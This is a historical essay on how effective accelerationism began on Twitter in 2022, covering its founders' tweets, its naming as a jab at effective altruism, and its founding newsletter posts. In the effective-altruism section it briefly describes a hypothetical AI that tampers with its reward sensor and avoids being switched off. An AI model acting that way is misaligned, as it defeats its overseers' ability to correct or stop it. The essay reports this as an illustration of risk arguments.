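# The founding and early growth of effective accelerationism on Twitter, 2022–2023

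## Twitter, effective altruism and accelerationism before May 2022

Effective accelerationism (e/acc, pronounced "ee-ack") is a movement whose supporters want faster technological progress, above all in artificial intelligence (AI), and oppose most attempts to hold it back. A few pseudonymous Twitter users launched it at the end of May 2022. By December 2023, the American national press had covered it, and *Forbes* had published the real name of its best-known founder, a physicist who tweeted as Beff Jezos.

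The name "effective accelerationism" combines the names of two movements that had little to do with each other. Effective altruism (EA) uses evidence and reasoning to find the best ways of doing good, and part of the movement works on the dangers of AI. Accelerationism is an older family of theories which hold that people should speed up capitalism and technology instead of resisting them. In *Tech Strikes Back* (The New Atlantis, Winter 2024), Nadia Asparouhova calls the name a jab at EA. By early 2022, many people who worked in technology knew of EA and could recognize the jab.

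### How effective altruism came to AI

EA grew out of the question of which charities achieve the most with a donation. Quartz's *Effective altruism is trying to save mankind from extinction* traces it to 2007, when the charity assessor GiveWell started, and to 2011, when the Centre for Effective Altruism opened in Britain and the movement got its current name.

Effective altruists came to AI through the same method that had produced the charity ratings. Open Philanthropy, a large EA-aligned grant-maker, chose its causes by how much was at stake, how few people were already working on the problem, and whether more work would help. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, one of its leaders, applied these tests to AI in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He gave at least a 10% chance that within 20 years AI would bring a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.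 He argued that such systems could help a terrorist or an authoritarian government build something terrible, or could cause a catastrophe by accident if their designers specified their goals badly. For example, a system that learns to maximize a reward signal might, if it became capable enough, tamper with the sensor that reports the reward and then avoid being switched off, because that would earn the highest score.

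Karnofsky thought a catastrophic accident was unlikely overall. But his method multiplied the chance of a harm by its size, so a small chance of global disaster could outweigh a near-certain smaller good. Few people also worked in AI safety, the research and advocacy aimed at preventing harm from advanced AI, and most of the few organizations in the field already had ties to EA. His longest-standing doubt had been whether anyone could do useful work so early, but conversations about open technical problems changed his mind.

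The argument depends heavily on that multiplication. Someone could accept all of EA's advice on charities and still refuse to base priorities on small probabilities of enormous losses. Karnofsky called much of his reasoning highly debatable. He also expected AI's effects to be mostly good, and he warned that publicity about the risks could bring premature regulation. Readers who know AI safety only through e/acc's hostile labels for its opponents, "doomer" and "decel" (for "decelerationist"), might not expect the last two remarks.

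Some sympathetic observers had misgivings even earlier. In the summer of 2015, the EA Global conference met on Google's campus in Mountain View, California. The journalist Dylan Matthews came away worried, and his account appeared on NextBillion as *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015). AI was a large part of the reason, according to *A response to Matthews on AI risk*, a reply on EA's online forum whose author otherwise admired his reporting on the movement. So seven years before e/acc existed, EA already had ties to one of the biggest technology companies, and its turn toward AI was controversial.

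Effective altruism then became much more visible because of its money. Will MacAskill, a philosopher and one of EA's founders, described the change in *Effective altruism and the current funding situation* (MacAskill, 2022), written that May, the month of the first e/acc tweets. He recalled that in 2013 about a dozen people worked in the Centre's office, a badly lit room in an estate agent's basement, for starting salaries of £15,000. By 2022 Open Philanthropy had potential assets of $14 billion from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had an estimated fortune of $24 billion and intended to give away nearly all of it. In February 2022 the FTX Future Fund announced that it would distribute at least $100 million that year and could in principle deploy $1 billion. Its interests included the safe development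 of AI. Gamboa (2022), in *FTX bankruptcy puts charitable donations in doubt*, reported that FTX went bankrupt that November and that Bankman-Fried's fortune almost disappeared.

Evidence from early 2022 shows that EA was well known and newly rich, but it doesn't show that EA had captured the tech industry. E/acc's founders believed that a monoculture had done so. MacAskill pointed out that the yearly return on all EA-aligned wealth was less than 1% of the revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Quartz, writing when EA was a little over ten years old, said that anyone working in computer science had a good chance of having heard of it. Asparouhova thinks that wealthy technologists had supported AI safety much as a financier supports the arts, out of goodwill and without serious engagement.

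### Accelerationism and the "/acc" suffix

The theorist Benjamin Noys coined the word "accelerationism" for a tendency he opposed, and the British philosopher Nick Land became the best-known thinker to be called an accelerationist. In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017), Land describes capitalism as a runaway feedback loop in which commerce and industry drive each other, with no purpose except more growth. In his account, humanity is the loop's "temporary host, not its master", and the only way forward is further into it.

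The "/acc" suffix came out of a political dispute among accelerationists. In 2013 Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams published a manifesto for an anti-capitalist version of accelerationism, which would keep the technology but abandon the market system. Their side became known as left-accelerationism, or l/acc, and the pro-capitalist side as right-accelerationism, or r/acc. Nick Land dismissed the left version, arguing that anything able to keep acceleration going would by definition be capital.

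A third group rejected the choice. Its members called their position unconditional accelerationism, since they thought no political programme could direct the process. Synthetic Zero's *Unconditional Acceleration and the Question of Praxis*, a blog post of 28 March 2017, spells out the full phrase before shortening it to "U/ACC", which suggests that its author did not expect every reader to know the label. Two months later Land used all three abbreviations in one sentence and directed readers to a Twitter hashtag where they could find the new group. In September 2018 Cosmonaut's *The Future is the Past*, a hostile critique from the left, referred to "accelerationist Twitter" as having its own right wing.

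More variants followed. *U/Acc Primer*, a reading list by the blogger Xenogothic with a note added in May 2020, mentions g/acc, bl/acc and z/acc and refers to "an alphabet of accelerationisms". The names had settled into a pattern of one or two letters, a slash and "acc". People familiar with that corner of Twitter would have read "e/acc" as another in the series, whatever its creators meant by it.

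The word "accelerationism" also had a bad name by then. A long article in *The Guardian* had introduced it to general readers on 11 May 2017. But according to Xenogothic's *Nowhere Fast* (2023), since the late 2010s most people had known it as a strategy of white supremacists who hoped to worsen social conflict through terror. Xenogothic wrote in January 2023, seven months after the first e/acc tweets, that the original philosophical scene had "dried up completely", and so evidently didn't think the newcomers had revived it. Noys (2025), in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, counts e/acc as a reappearance of accelerationism and places it in "the upper levels of the corporate world". That description suits the investors and executives who took up the label in 2023, but fits poorly with the pseudonymous accounts that launched it.

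### Handles, bios, Spaces and newsletters

In 2022, each Twitter account had a unique handle beginning with "@", a display name and a short bio. Users could write more or less what they liked in all three, and Twitter did not require legal names. The display name appeared beside every tweet and reply, so a supporter who added "e/acc" to it advertised the movement with each post, whatever its subject. Users could remove the tag in seconds, and their public profiles did not show earlier versions.

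Asparouhova writes that Jezos and many of the people he talked to worked at large technology companies, were frustrated there, and tweeted under pseudonyms so they could vent without getting into trouble at work. A pseudonymous account, unlike an anonymous one, has a lasting identity, so its owner can gain followers, friends and a reputation while staying hidden.

Asparouhova traces e/acc to late-night Twitter Spaces held by Jezos and a handful of other accounts "in the early days of the Covid pandemic". A Space is a live public audio conversation that anyone can join, in which the host chooses who speaks. The format suits long, loose discussion among people who have never met, and speakers need not show their faces. Listeners can't replay a Space unless the host recorded it. Twitter only began testing Spaces at the end of 2020, so either the talks began later than Asparouhova's phrase suggests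 or they started somewhere else.

Tweets were limited to 280 characters. Writers could chain them into threads, but threads are awkward to read and hard to cite. For longer texts they could use Substack, a newsletter service that let them publish at any length without an editor. Each text had its own web address and could be emailed to subscribers. Substack served e/acc as blogs had served the older accelerationists. Noys recalls that blogs gave them room for extended argument, while Twitter gave the same debates a short and pungent form.

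### The mood in technology before ChatGPT

Asparouhova gives a full account of how technology workers felt in these years, though she wrote it afterwards. She writes that the public adored the industry until the 2016 presidential election, after which politicians and the press blamed it for many things, including Donald Trump's victory. Technologists lost their sense of identity and looked for a new one. Some became remorseful and campaigned against the harms of social media. Some read Land and the pseudonymous blogger Mencius Moldbug and gave up on liberal democracy. Others decided that America had stopped valuing progress. In 2019 the economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, called in *The Atlantic* for a new science of progress. Their article, published at the time, shows that an organized case for faster progress was circulating in technology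 circles three years before e/acc.

The evidence that engineers loathed themselves is weaker and comes largely from Jezos. In a Twitter Space in March 2023, he said that e/acc arose when talented engineers at big companies felt crushed by bureaucracy. In a later Space, he described a "mind virus" that made engineers hate themselves and said he had wanted an ideology in which builders were the heroes. He had worked at a big company for three years and knew some of these engineers, but he was also promoting e/acc as the cure. The New Atlantis essay cites no survey of technology workers from 2022 that would show how many felt this way.

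EA documents from the spring of 2022 have a different tone. The FTX Future Fund asked for projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year. MacAskill told his colleagues that frugality now mattered less than saving time, and urged "judicious ambition". He also worried that a reputation for extravagance would put off serious people, and that researchers might drift toward whatever beliefs attracted grants. These were the concerns of a movement with more money than it knew how to spend. The documents reveal little about an engineer three levels down at Google, but they show how EA would have looked to one from outside that spring.

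AI received less attention before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Asparouhova describes the people who worried about AI before then as a niche subculture. She doubts that disputes over AI safety explain e/acc's later popularity, because many of its supporters had no involvement with AI. She points instead to resentment at years of public suspicion toward technology in general. Her explanation is more plausible for May 2022, because few people outside that subculture had yet taken a side on AI.

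### What survives

Nearly all of this happened online, which makes the record large but fragile. Once a tweet is deleted, historians depend on screenshots and other people's quotations for its date and wording. Williams deleted the blog where, according to Xenogothic's *A Further Fragment on Unconditional Accelerationism*, he had first asked the founding questions of the older accelerationist movement. Newsletter posts last better, although their authors can revise them after publication. Unrecorded Twitter Spaces survive only in listeners' memories and in tweets from the time. Reports of profile tags and engagement counts tend to pick out famous names, which don't show how many other people joined or when. Press coverage mostly came a year or more after the launch, when the founders had become practised at telling the story. The founders' recollections fill many of the gaps, but the founders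 have an interest in who had the idea first and what it was supposed to mean.

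## The first tweets and the choice of name

The earliest surviving use of the phrase "effective accelerationism" is in a Twitter reply timestamped 12:12 AM on 31 May 2022. The main record of how e/acc got its name is *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)*, an entry in Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of internet jokes and fads. The entry preserves that reply and a handful of posts from the days before and after.

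Four accounts appear in it. The name @bayeslord plays on Bayes's theorem, a rule for updating probabilities with new evidence. @creatine_cycle, a name from muscle biochemistry, went by "jayden". @zestular went by "swarthy", and his friends called him Zesty. @BasedBeff was the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who went by Beff Jezos, which is Jeff Bezos with the initials swapped. "Based" is slang for not caring what respectable people think. Kevin Roose called names like these "inside-joke pseudonyms" in *The Automation Race*, a December 2023 column for *The New York Times*.

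### Three days of posts

The earliest post, by bayeslord on 30 May, doesn't contain the name. He wrote that he was "a bit apprehensive about all of this" and understood why other people were, but that the train "isn't slowing down". He said that nobody could re-engineer the economy to avoid what was coming or "melt the GPUs", and that every problem "must be solved online". GPUs (graphics processing units) are the chips on which developers train AI models, so "all of this" presumably meant the progress of AI. "Online" probably has its engineering sense, describing a system that learns and corrects itself while it is running. Jezos later used the word that way in a Twitter Space in March 2023, when he told listeners that a culture needed to be "online and adaptive", according to diyhpl.us' typed notes on the event, *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023).

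On 31 May creatine_cycle tweeted, "Just invented a new philosophy with the boys, nbd" ("no big deal"), and tagged the other three accounts. swarthy replied with the name, first as "e/acc" and then in full. The saved copy appears to show creatine_cycle's tweet as two minutes old. The reply came so quickly that the group had probably already chosen the name, in the conversation that "just" refers to.

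Another tweet from 31 May confirms that there had been a conversation. Jezos told the account @BlochChinas that "at least in our conversation" the group had concentrated on "post-humanist angles". He described an optimization process that had created life and intelligence, and said effective accelerationism aimed to widen its scope. The same day, swarthy published the May post, the newsletter post that first defined e/acc at length, which included both this tweet and bayeslord's remark about the train. Jezos's tweet had one retweet and three likes when the surviving copy was made.

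His next preserved tweet, stamped 3:20 AM on 1 June, is much angrier. He wrote that effective accelerationism is what happens when machine-learning engineers "have had enough of technocrats and authoritarians" who want to be the gatekeepers of AI. He finished, "Help unleash the beast, or get out of the way."

These posts make different cases for the same cause. On 30 May bayeslord was uneasy about AI and thought that nobody could stop it. Jezos then gave a cosmic argument that involved neither engineers nor regulators, and by 1 June he was eager for AI and blamed the people trying to stop it. The four friends evidently had a name before they had an agreed doctrine. That fits bayeslord's account in March 2023 that over a month or two of talk they had found beliefs many people already held, and had then "put a joke label" on them.

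### Melting the GPUs

The phrase about melting GPUs goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the most pessimistic writers on AI safety. In September 2021, in an online chat that moderators later published as a transcript, Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about how hard it would be to make a very capable AI do what its makers want. (Richard Ngo, also an AI researcher, was the more hopeful of the two.)

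Yudkowsky considered what would happen once someone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a person's, and could scale it up to a dangerous level. In the best case, he thought, only a few groups would have such a system for between three months and two years, and they could agree to hold back. After that, too many others would have it, and one of them would increase its intelligence enough to destroy the world. He concluded that the first group would have to use its own AGI in that time to do something drastic enough to stop everyone else, which he called a "pivotal act". His standard example was building self-replicating nanomachines to melt every GPU on Earth.

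He wasn't proposing to do it. The machines would have to work safely all over the open world, which would demand very precise control of the AI, and he believed some other act would be easier. But every act he thought powerful enough was also far outside what politicians could discuss. The GPU example conveyed the scale of action he thought was needed, and he could truthfully tell anyone it appalled that he had no such plan.

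Yudkowsky (2022) gave a longer statement in *AGI ruin*, but he published it on the forum LessWrong on 5 June, six days after bayeslord's tweet. *AGI ruin* also refers to burning the GPUs, whereas the tweet and the 2021 chat both use "melt". The tweet mentions no names, so only its wording links it to Yudkowsky, but the phrase is odd enough that coincidence seems unlikely.

If the tweet is read as a reply to Yudkowsky, it rules out something he had never recommended, but it does reject his assumption that somebody must halt AI development everywhere. The two also agreed on more than their followers might expect, since Yudkowsky had come close to saying that the train isn't slowing down. *AGI ruin* argued that the leading companies could not solve the problem by deciding not to build AGI, because GPUs are everywhere, algorithms keep improving, and weaker and weaker groups would become able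 to build it.

The disagreement was over solving problems "online", the usual engineering method of running a system, watching it fail and trying again. Yudkowsky thought this method would stop working once a single failure could kill everyone, after which people would have to get the essentials right on the "first critical try". If he was right, bayeslord's advice would lead to disaster. But the advice is ordinary good engineering if AI systems first fail in small, recoverable ways that teach engineers what they need to know about stronger systems. Neither the tweet nor any other preserved post contains an argument on this point.

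### Clocks and display names

None of the preserved times includes a time zone. Twitter displays times in the viewer's time zone, so copies of the same tweet can show different dates. If 12:12 AM was San Francisco time, swarthy typed the name just after midnight on 31 May. If it was Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), it was 5:12 PM on 30 May in San Francisco, where creatine_cycle was staying. Midnight fits the group's habits better, since bayeslord remembered talking in Spaces at three or four in the morning, but habits are weak evidence for a particular night. The tweet about technocrats, marked 3:20 AM on 1 June, has the same problem. If that time is in UTC, it was still the evening of 31 May in California.

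The order of the first two posts is slightly uncertain. The copy of bayeslord's tweet about the train gives a date but no hour. If both copies used the same time zone, he posted between a few minutes and a day before swarthy's reply. If they used different time zones, he could have posted several hours after it. He would then have been commenting on a philosophy his friends had already named, and it would be harder to explain why his tweet doesn't use the name.

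Display names need just as much care, because a copy of an old tweet may show the name the account was using when someone made the copy. In the May post, bayeslord's tweet of 30 May appears under the name "bayeslord (e/acc)". He probably added the label to his profile within the next day or two, and the copy shows the new name. Otherwise, the label would have been in his profile before its first surviving use. The Internet Archive saved the May post on 2 June, so if the copy comes from that version, he had changed his profile by then.

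The exchange between creatine_cycle and swarthy is better evidence of how the accounts looked that night, because the copy seems to have been made only minutes after creatine_cycle's tweet. His full display name was "jayden (SF 05/18 - 06/04)", which announced a visit to San Francisco due to end on 4 June. Neither account has "e/acc" in its display name. Jezos's does in his tweet of 1 June, but Know Your Meme took that tweet from Twitter and not from an archive, and other figures in the entry date from about ten months after June 2022. He could have added the label at any time in between.

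Know Your Meme calls these posts the "earliest known" references to e/acc, but there may have been earlier ones that better copies of these tweets would not reveal. People who meet in unrecorded audio conversations usually say a new word before they type it, and someone may have typed this one earlier in a tweet that has since disappeared. The reply shows that Zesty was the first to write the name in a surviving tweet, but it can't show who thought of it. Jezos's memory is consistent with the reply, since he said in March 2023 that he thought Zesty had named it. Zesty was not there to comment because, bayeslord explained, he was in an "off-cycle" from Twitter.

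### The launch tweet and its reception

Jezos made the formal announcement in a tweet that The New Atlantis quotes and dates to May 2022, without giving the day. "Introducing effective accelerationism," he wrote. He called e/acc a direct product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere" and hoped that readers would join "this new endeavour". If the name was new on the night of swarthy's reply, the May date can be right only if the launch followed within about a day.

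"Schizosphere" combines "schizo", slang for feverish posting that leaps from one idea to another, with the ending of "blogosphere". Jezos claimed a disreputable origin for his movement while using the language of a company prospectus to invite the public to join. He later admitted that the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost", a deliberately unserious post. That tone is useful for a new movement because its author can disown the whole thing if it is poorly received.

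Many readers were puzzled, and several asked, with an expletive, what e/acc was. The political scientist Samo Burja was disappointed. He wrote that accelerationism was "unfortunately now just a buzzword", which he supposed was unavoidable for Twitter subcultures. Someone who had watched l/acc, r/acc and u/acc come and go might well react that way. In the words the magazine quotes, Burja treated e/acc as a late and diluted form of accelerationism and ignored the reference to effective altruism.

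Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and prominent critic of the technology industry, called e/acc's supporters "absolutely bonkers" and complained of their fanaticism. The New Atlantis mentions her remark alongside Burja's but dates neither. Gebru shared a link to the July notes, the founders' second long text, in February 2023, and she may well have made the comment that month. If so, she was responding to a movement that was already spreading, and her comment isn't evidence of how people received the launch.

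Most of the reactions dated to 2022 are jokes. On 19 June a user called Andrej posted a design for an e/acc flag, in which the red stood for "(the red shift of) unstoppable progress" and small stars represented technology, the market, alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) and "poasting". In July someone adapted the Sermon on the Mount so that the e/acc inherited the earth. In October Bryan Cheong called the combination of a shortage of the stimulant Adderall and San Francisco's decriminalization of magic mushrooms a "critical hit against e/acc". The next day another user, who was not impressed, reported that an e/acc supporter at a party had told him the point was to let the robots kill us and explore the galaxy.

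These tweets show that within three weeks of the launch, people outside the founding four were using the label in jokes. The jokes are about drugs, robots and posting, and none requires any knowledge of effective altruism. The tweets come from an encyclopedia of memes, which naturally collects jokes, so they can't show what most people thought.

### What the name borrows

Effective accelerationism has the same initials as effective altruism, the movement its name parodied. The "/acc" ending avoided confusion between the two and placed the name in an older series of accelerationist labels.

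The letters in the best-known older labels stood for political stances, but the "e" in e/acc stands for "effective," a word with no political meaning taken from effective altruism. Effective altruism's method had led Karnofsky to recommend work on the dangers of AI. The founders of e/acc attached the same adjective to the opposite policy. The name insults effective altruists by implying that, despite their calculations, they had picked a harmful course.

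The founders were less clear about what "effective" meant when they applied it to themselves. In the May post, swarthy defined e/acc as ideas and practices meant to "maximize the probability of the technocapital singularity", the imagined point at which markets and technology outgrow human control. The phrase "maximize the probability" could have come from an effective altruist. In March 2023 Jezos said supporters should look for the place where their own work would do most to speed up the "techno-capital machine", much as effective altruists tell graduates to look for the career where they can do the most good.

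In the same conversation Amjad Masad, who runs the software company Replit, explained "effective" differently. He said Marxists had expected capitalism to collapse from its own contradictions, while e/acc saw it as something that "keeps giving", and this was the effective part. Nobody in diyhpl.us's notes remarks that his explanation was unrelated to Jezos's. The founders probably chose "effective" to echo "effective altruism", and people found meanings for it later, though both meanings may have been there from the start.

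### Joke, jab or rival

Two of the four founders have said that they meant the name as a joke. bayeslord called it a joke label, and Jezos said that effective altruism was popular "and we decided to troll them a bit". Outside observers have described the name in similar terms. Asparouhova called it a "jab", which is a little more hostile than Roose's "cheeky response", and *Business Insider*, in a passage quoted in Language Log's *Effective X*, called it a "riff".

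All of them, however, come from 2023 or later. None of the preserved tweets from the three days mentions effective altruism. Jezos's complaint about technocrats and authoritarians could refer equally well to effective altruists, regulators or his own managers. The best evidence from the time is the May post, in which, according to Know Your Meme, swarthy listed some "misconceptions" about e/acc, including that it was the same as effective altruism or as right-accelerationism.

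On the day of the name's first surviving use, the man who wrote it knew it would remind people of effective altruism and warned readers not to take the resemblance literally. His warning rules out the idea that e/acc began as a branch of that movement, made up of effective altruists who favored speed. The name could still have been meant as a joke, an insult or a serious challenge.

Some effective altruists felt insulted by the name. One complained on the movement's online forum in 2024 that the founders had chosen it to mock people like the writer. The same person still thought e/acc had a case to answer, and wrote several thousand words on the best arguments for speeding up AI, including the possibility that a superintelligence could protect humanity from other human-made dangers. A participant in *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a discussion on the same forum, saw no such case,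 arguing that "vibes, image, and rhetoric" drove e/acc and that effective altruists would have to confront it on those terms.

worldspiritsockpuppet, in *What is up with e/acc*, doubts that it was ever much of a rival. (The blog belongs to Katja Grace, who studies the risks of AI.) The few supporters she had met all held unusual views that didn't match one another's, and she suspects that the movement "barely exists". In her account, e/acc made an excellent villain. It upset people who worried about AI, so they kept talking about it, and it gave journalists a colorful opponent to interview. Her point about journalists concerns later years, when e/acc had famous supporters. But a name that needles an established movement would attract that kind of attention from the beginning, and would do so whether or not there was much behind it.

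The posts suggest that the disagreement was serious, though the name was chosen casually. Whoever wrote about melting GPUs knew an obscure AI safety argument well enough to use its vocabulary, and had an answer to it. The name came out of an evening among friends, one of whom announced it on Twitter with "nbd". Its resemblance to "effective altruism" made it easy to see two opposing schools, and some people went on to argue as if they existed.

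### After FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, went bankrupt in November 2022, more than five months after the first e/acc tweets, so its collapse did not influence the choice of name. If anything, the founders were reacting to the strength of effective altruism that spring. In March 2023 bayeslord recalled talking with Jezos, apparently in January 2022, about a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He loosely paraphrased Bostrom as wanting worldwide surveillance and a world government to protect civilization from dangerous inventions. He said that people like Bankman-Fried had been gaining power and pushing politics in a certain direction, and that he had begun to find such a future plausible. He was speaking after the bankruptcy, so hindsight may have made Bankman-Fried more prominent in his memory than he was at the time.

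After FTX's bankruptcy, more people could understand the joke in the name "effective accelerationism", which until then had mostly been clear to people in technology. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* says that as Bankman-Fried rose and fell, people outside Silicon Valley heard of effective altruism for the first time, many of them through a scandal. Mother Jones could later explain e/acc as a repudiation of the movement that the "disgraced crypto mogul" had backed, which general readers could follow without knowing anything about charity ratings or the risks of AI.

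FTX's collapse also gave the founders an argument. In March 2023 bayeslord called Bankman-Fried "a perfect example" of effective altruism's central mistake, the belief that clever people can plan for distant outcomes by betting on small probabilities. Masad added that effective altruists had since retreated from a complete system of ethics to a narrower fear of AGI. Bayeslord's claim is open to question. Karnofsky's case for AI safety made the same kind of bet, but FTX's bankruptcy is poor evidence about whether that case was sound. The argument worked well enough as a taunt, and it let the founders present a name they had chosen for fun as foresight.

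It is much harder to say whether any of this won supporters for e/acc. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month, and the sudden public interest in AI would have helped a pro-AI movement even without the scandal. Later explanations of the joke also didn't always rely on Bankman-Fried. A year after the bankruptcy, Roose introduced effective altruism through its work on charity and AI safety, and the version of his column reprinted by the Indian newspaper DT Next doesn't mention FTX.

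The resemblance also had a drawback. In the May post, swarthy had told readers not to confuse effective accelerationism with effective altruism. The technology critic Molly White understood the difference, but in Citation Needed she criticized them as a pair, saying that each offered its followers an easy way to brand themselves as deep-thinking do-gooders.

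## The founding newsletter posts of May and July 2022

The founding group explained e/acc at length in two newsletter posts. Swarthy published the first in his Substack newsletter, *swarthy's sensibles*, on 31 May 2022, though some later accounts credit the post to all four founders. Jezos and bayeslord published the second, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, on 10 July.

### The argument of the May post

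Swarthy built much of the May post from quotations. The copy on Know Your Meme opens with a line from Nick Land's 2017 introduction to accelerationism, where he calls accelerationism "simply the self-awareness of capitalism". Ten numbered points follow, interspersed with tweets by Elon Musk, bayeslord and Jezos, and another passage from Land appears near the end.

The vocabulary is just as mixed. "Hyper-parameters" comes from machine learning, where it means the settings an engineer chooses before training a model. "Deterritorialisation" comes from the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, who used it to describe how capitalism and other forces detach people and customs from their old places. Swarthy explained neither word, and was evidently writing for the small part of Twitter familiar with both.

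He started from the value judgment that humanity's overarching goal is "to preserve the light of consciousness". He followed it with a 2018 tweet in which Musk used the same phrase to argue for settling other planets. He then claimed as fact that technology and markets, which he combined as "technocapital", are becoming more powerful at an accelerating rate and that nobody can stop them.

The next points are warnings. Advancing technology makes it easier to wipe out all conscious life in our corner of the universe, but trying to stall progress "isn't risk free" either. Rapid change makes society less stable and helps "mind viruses" spread. Whoever first controls the hyper-parameters of AI and technocapital will have immense power over the future of consciousness.

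Swarthy then wrote that humans have agency "RIGHT NOW" and can affect when the process reaches its turning point. He ended by defining e/acc as making a technocapital singularity more likely, which would allow "emergent consciousness" to flourish.

Some of these steps support one another. If technology makes extinction easier, anyone who values consciousness has a reason to act, and if the first people to control AI will hold great power, there is a reason to act soon. An AI safety researcher could agree with both points. The philosopher Émile Torres, in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, noted that the warning about extinction closely matches the views of effective altruists. Toby Ord, a founder of that movement, also expects the risk to grow with each century of technological progress.

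The remark about stalling is too weak to support the policy that swarthy drew from it, because every course of action carries some risk. To justify going faster, he needed to argue that delay is more dangerous than haste, but the surviving text does not compare the two.

### "Cannot be stopped" and "we have to do something"

The biggest tension in the May post is between its claim that nobody can stop technocapital and its call to help it along. If the process is unstoppable, it is hard to see why it needs help or how anyone could make its final stage more likely. Unconditional accelerationists had started from a similar premise and given up on political programmes.

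Swarthy used Land's words to get from one claim to the other. In the passage he borrowed, accelerationism can only respond to "We have to do something" with "You're finally saying that now?" Land was taunting people who had noticed too late. His essay doesn't explain what they could usefully do, and he was not recruiting them for a project.

There are at least two ways to reconcile these claims. Swarthy may have meant that nobody could stop technocapital on purpose but that a catastrophe could. Making the singularity more likely would then mean, above all, keeping civilization alive long enough to reach it, and e/acc would have much in common with AI safety. Or he may have thought that the outcome was fixed but the timing and the people in charge were not. His remarks about the turning point and about control of the hyper-parameters fit this reading better. It makes e/acc a race in which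 the right people, whom he didn't name, need to hurry.

Another step is missing between the goal and the definition. Swarthy wanted to preserve consciousness and wanted the technocapital singularity, but the singularity helps preserve consciousness only if whatever comes out of it is conscious.

### The "unthinkable" lifeforms

Kevin Roose's column of December 2023 may preserve the missing step. Roose quoted a manifesto that the founders posted in 2022, in which they hoped to "usher in the next evolution of consciousness, creating unthinkable next-generation lifeforms". He did not give its title or exact date.

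The line probably belongs to the May post, though it could come from a later one. Know Your Meme's copy jumps from point 3, on the force that nobody can stop, to point 6, on technology as leverage. A sentence about new forms of consciousness would fit between them, because it would explain why someone who wants to preserve consciousness should welcome technocapital. Swarthy also used "usher in" a few lines later, about the people who would be first to control AI.

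If the line does come from the May post, the idea of new forms of life was part of e/acc from the start, rather than a later, more radical addition to a simple defense of technology.

Critics focused on this part of e/acc. Peter Park, an AI researcher at MIT who also runs an AI safety advocacy group, told Roose that the idea of replacing humanity with AI had inspired the whole ideology. The quoted passage predicts new beings but doesn't specify whether they would live alongside people or replace them. The July notes are more explicit on this point.

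### The July notes

Jezos and bayeslord described the July notes as "quickly put together" after several public and private conversations about the thinking that had led to e/acc. The notes therefore preserve some of what the group had been discussing in unrecorded Spaces. But they were written after the name had begun to circulate, so readers can't use them to tell which ideas came before it.

The notes also show that the founders didn't agree on everything. They wrote, "Parts of e/acc (e.g. Beff) consider ourselves post-humanists", and would hardly have singled out Jezos if the others had all felt the same way.

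The argument begins with the claim that matter tends to rearrange itself into forms that capture energy from their surroundings and use it to maintain and copy themselves. On this view, life is one result. Evolution is the same process working over generations, and intelligence is a faster version, since an animal that recognizes patterns can adapt how it finds food within its own lifetime. Consciousness appears once intelligence is large enough and has enough layers, much as water freezes at a certain temperature.

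Organisms also form larger units, such as companies and states, which the authors called "meta-organisms". These compete for resources, which under capitalism usually go to the ones useful to civilization as a whole. The authors concluded that capitalism is itself a form of intelligence. For example, when copper runs short, its price rises, so manufacturers switch to aluminum and miners look for more copper, though none of them needs to understand the whole economy.

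A footnote credits Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. Land gave humanity only a temporary part in capitalism's growth, whereas Jezos and bayeslord expected capitalism to serve civilization. They said little about cases in which it doesn't. For example, a factory that dumps its waste in a river can be profitable because it doesn't pay for the harm to its neighbors, and the market will then send resources to it.

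### Variety against control

The authors' main political claim is that competition among many different approaches works better than control from the top. They took their mathematics from Ronald Fisher, a British statistician and geneticist, whose "fundamental theorem of natural selection" links the speed of improvement in a population to its variety. In a simple version, different groups grow at different fixed rates *w*, and the average rate *w̄* rises at a speed equal to the variance of the rates:

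d*w̄*/d*t* = Var(*w*)

Suppose half of a population grows by 2% a year and the other half by 10%. The average growth rate is 6%, and it initially rises by about 0.16 percentage points a year as the faster half becomes a larger share of the population. If everyone grew by 6%, the average would stay at 6%. Jezos and bayeslord inferred that regulators slow progress when they make everyone do things the same way.

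The theorem supports only part of that conclusion. It applies when successful members of a population pass on whatever made them successful, and "fitness" means growth, so a highly contagious virus is very fit. It also doesn't account for the possibility that one member of a population destroys the others. In a Twitter Space in March 2023, according to diyhpl.us, Jezos conceded that more variance brings more potential for both harm and gain. Accepting more variance makes sense if society can recover from the worst outcome. Yudkowsky argued for caution because he thought society could not recover from the worst outcome of a sufficiently powerful AI.

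The July notes also argue against central control on grounds that don't depend on Fisher. Officials see only part of what is happening, information decays as it passes up a hierarchy, and one corrupt person at the top can do a great deal of damage. The notes argue that even a government that watched everyone would fail if it relied on models simple enough for people to read, because society is too chaotic for such models to predict. The economist Friedrich Hayek had made a similar case against central planning long before. These are good reasons to doubt that officials could plan an economy in detail, but weaker reasons to oppose a ban on one dangerous product, which doesn't require a forecast of everything else.

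Swarthy wrote that the people who first controlled AI and technocapital would have immense power over the future. Six weeks later, Jezos and bayeslord wrote that precise control of such a system was practically impossible. Readers who took both posts as doctrine would have to decide whether to seek that control.

The closest thing to a political proposal in the posts was a note about "network states", the technology investor Balaji Srinivasan's idea that online communities could develop into self-governing societies. In the note, an archipelago of such states, each with different rules, would compete for members and money until several good forms of government emerged.

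### Life without biology

The authors wrote that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". The biological substrate is the living tissue that human minds run on. They argued that most of the universe's usable energy lies beyond the solar system, and that intelligence would have to move into non-biological material to reach it. They predicted that attachment to the human form would one day look as parochial as the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. They also argued that humans would not exist if every earlier species had been able to fear and prevent its own successors.

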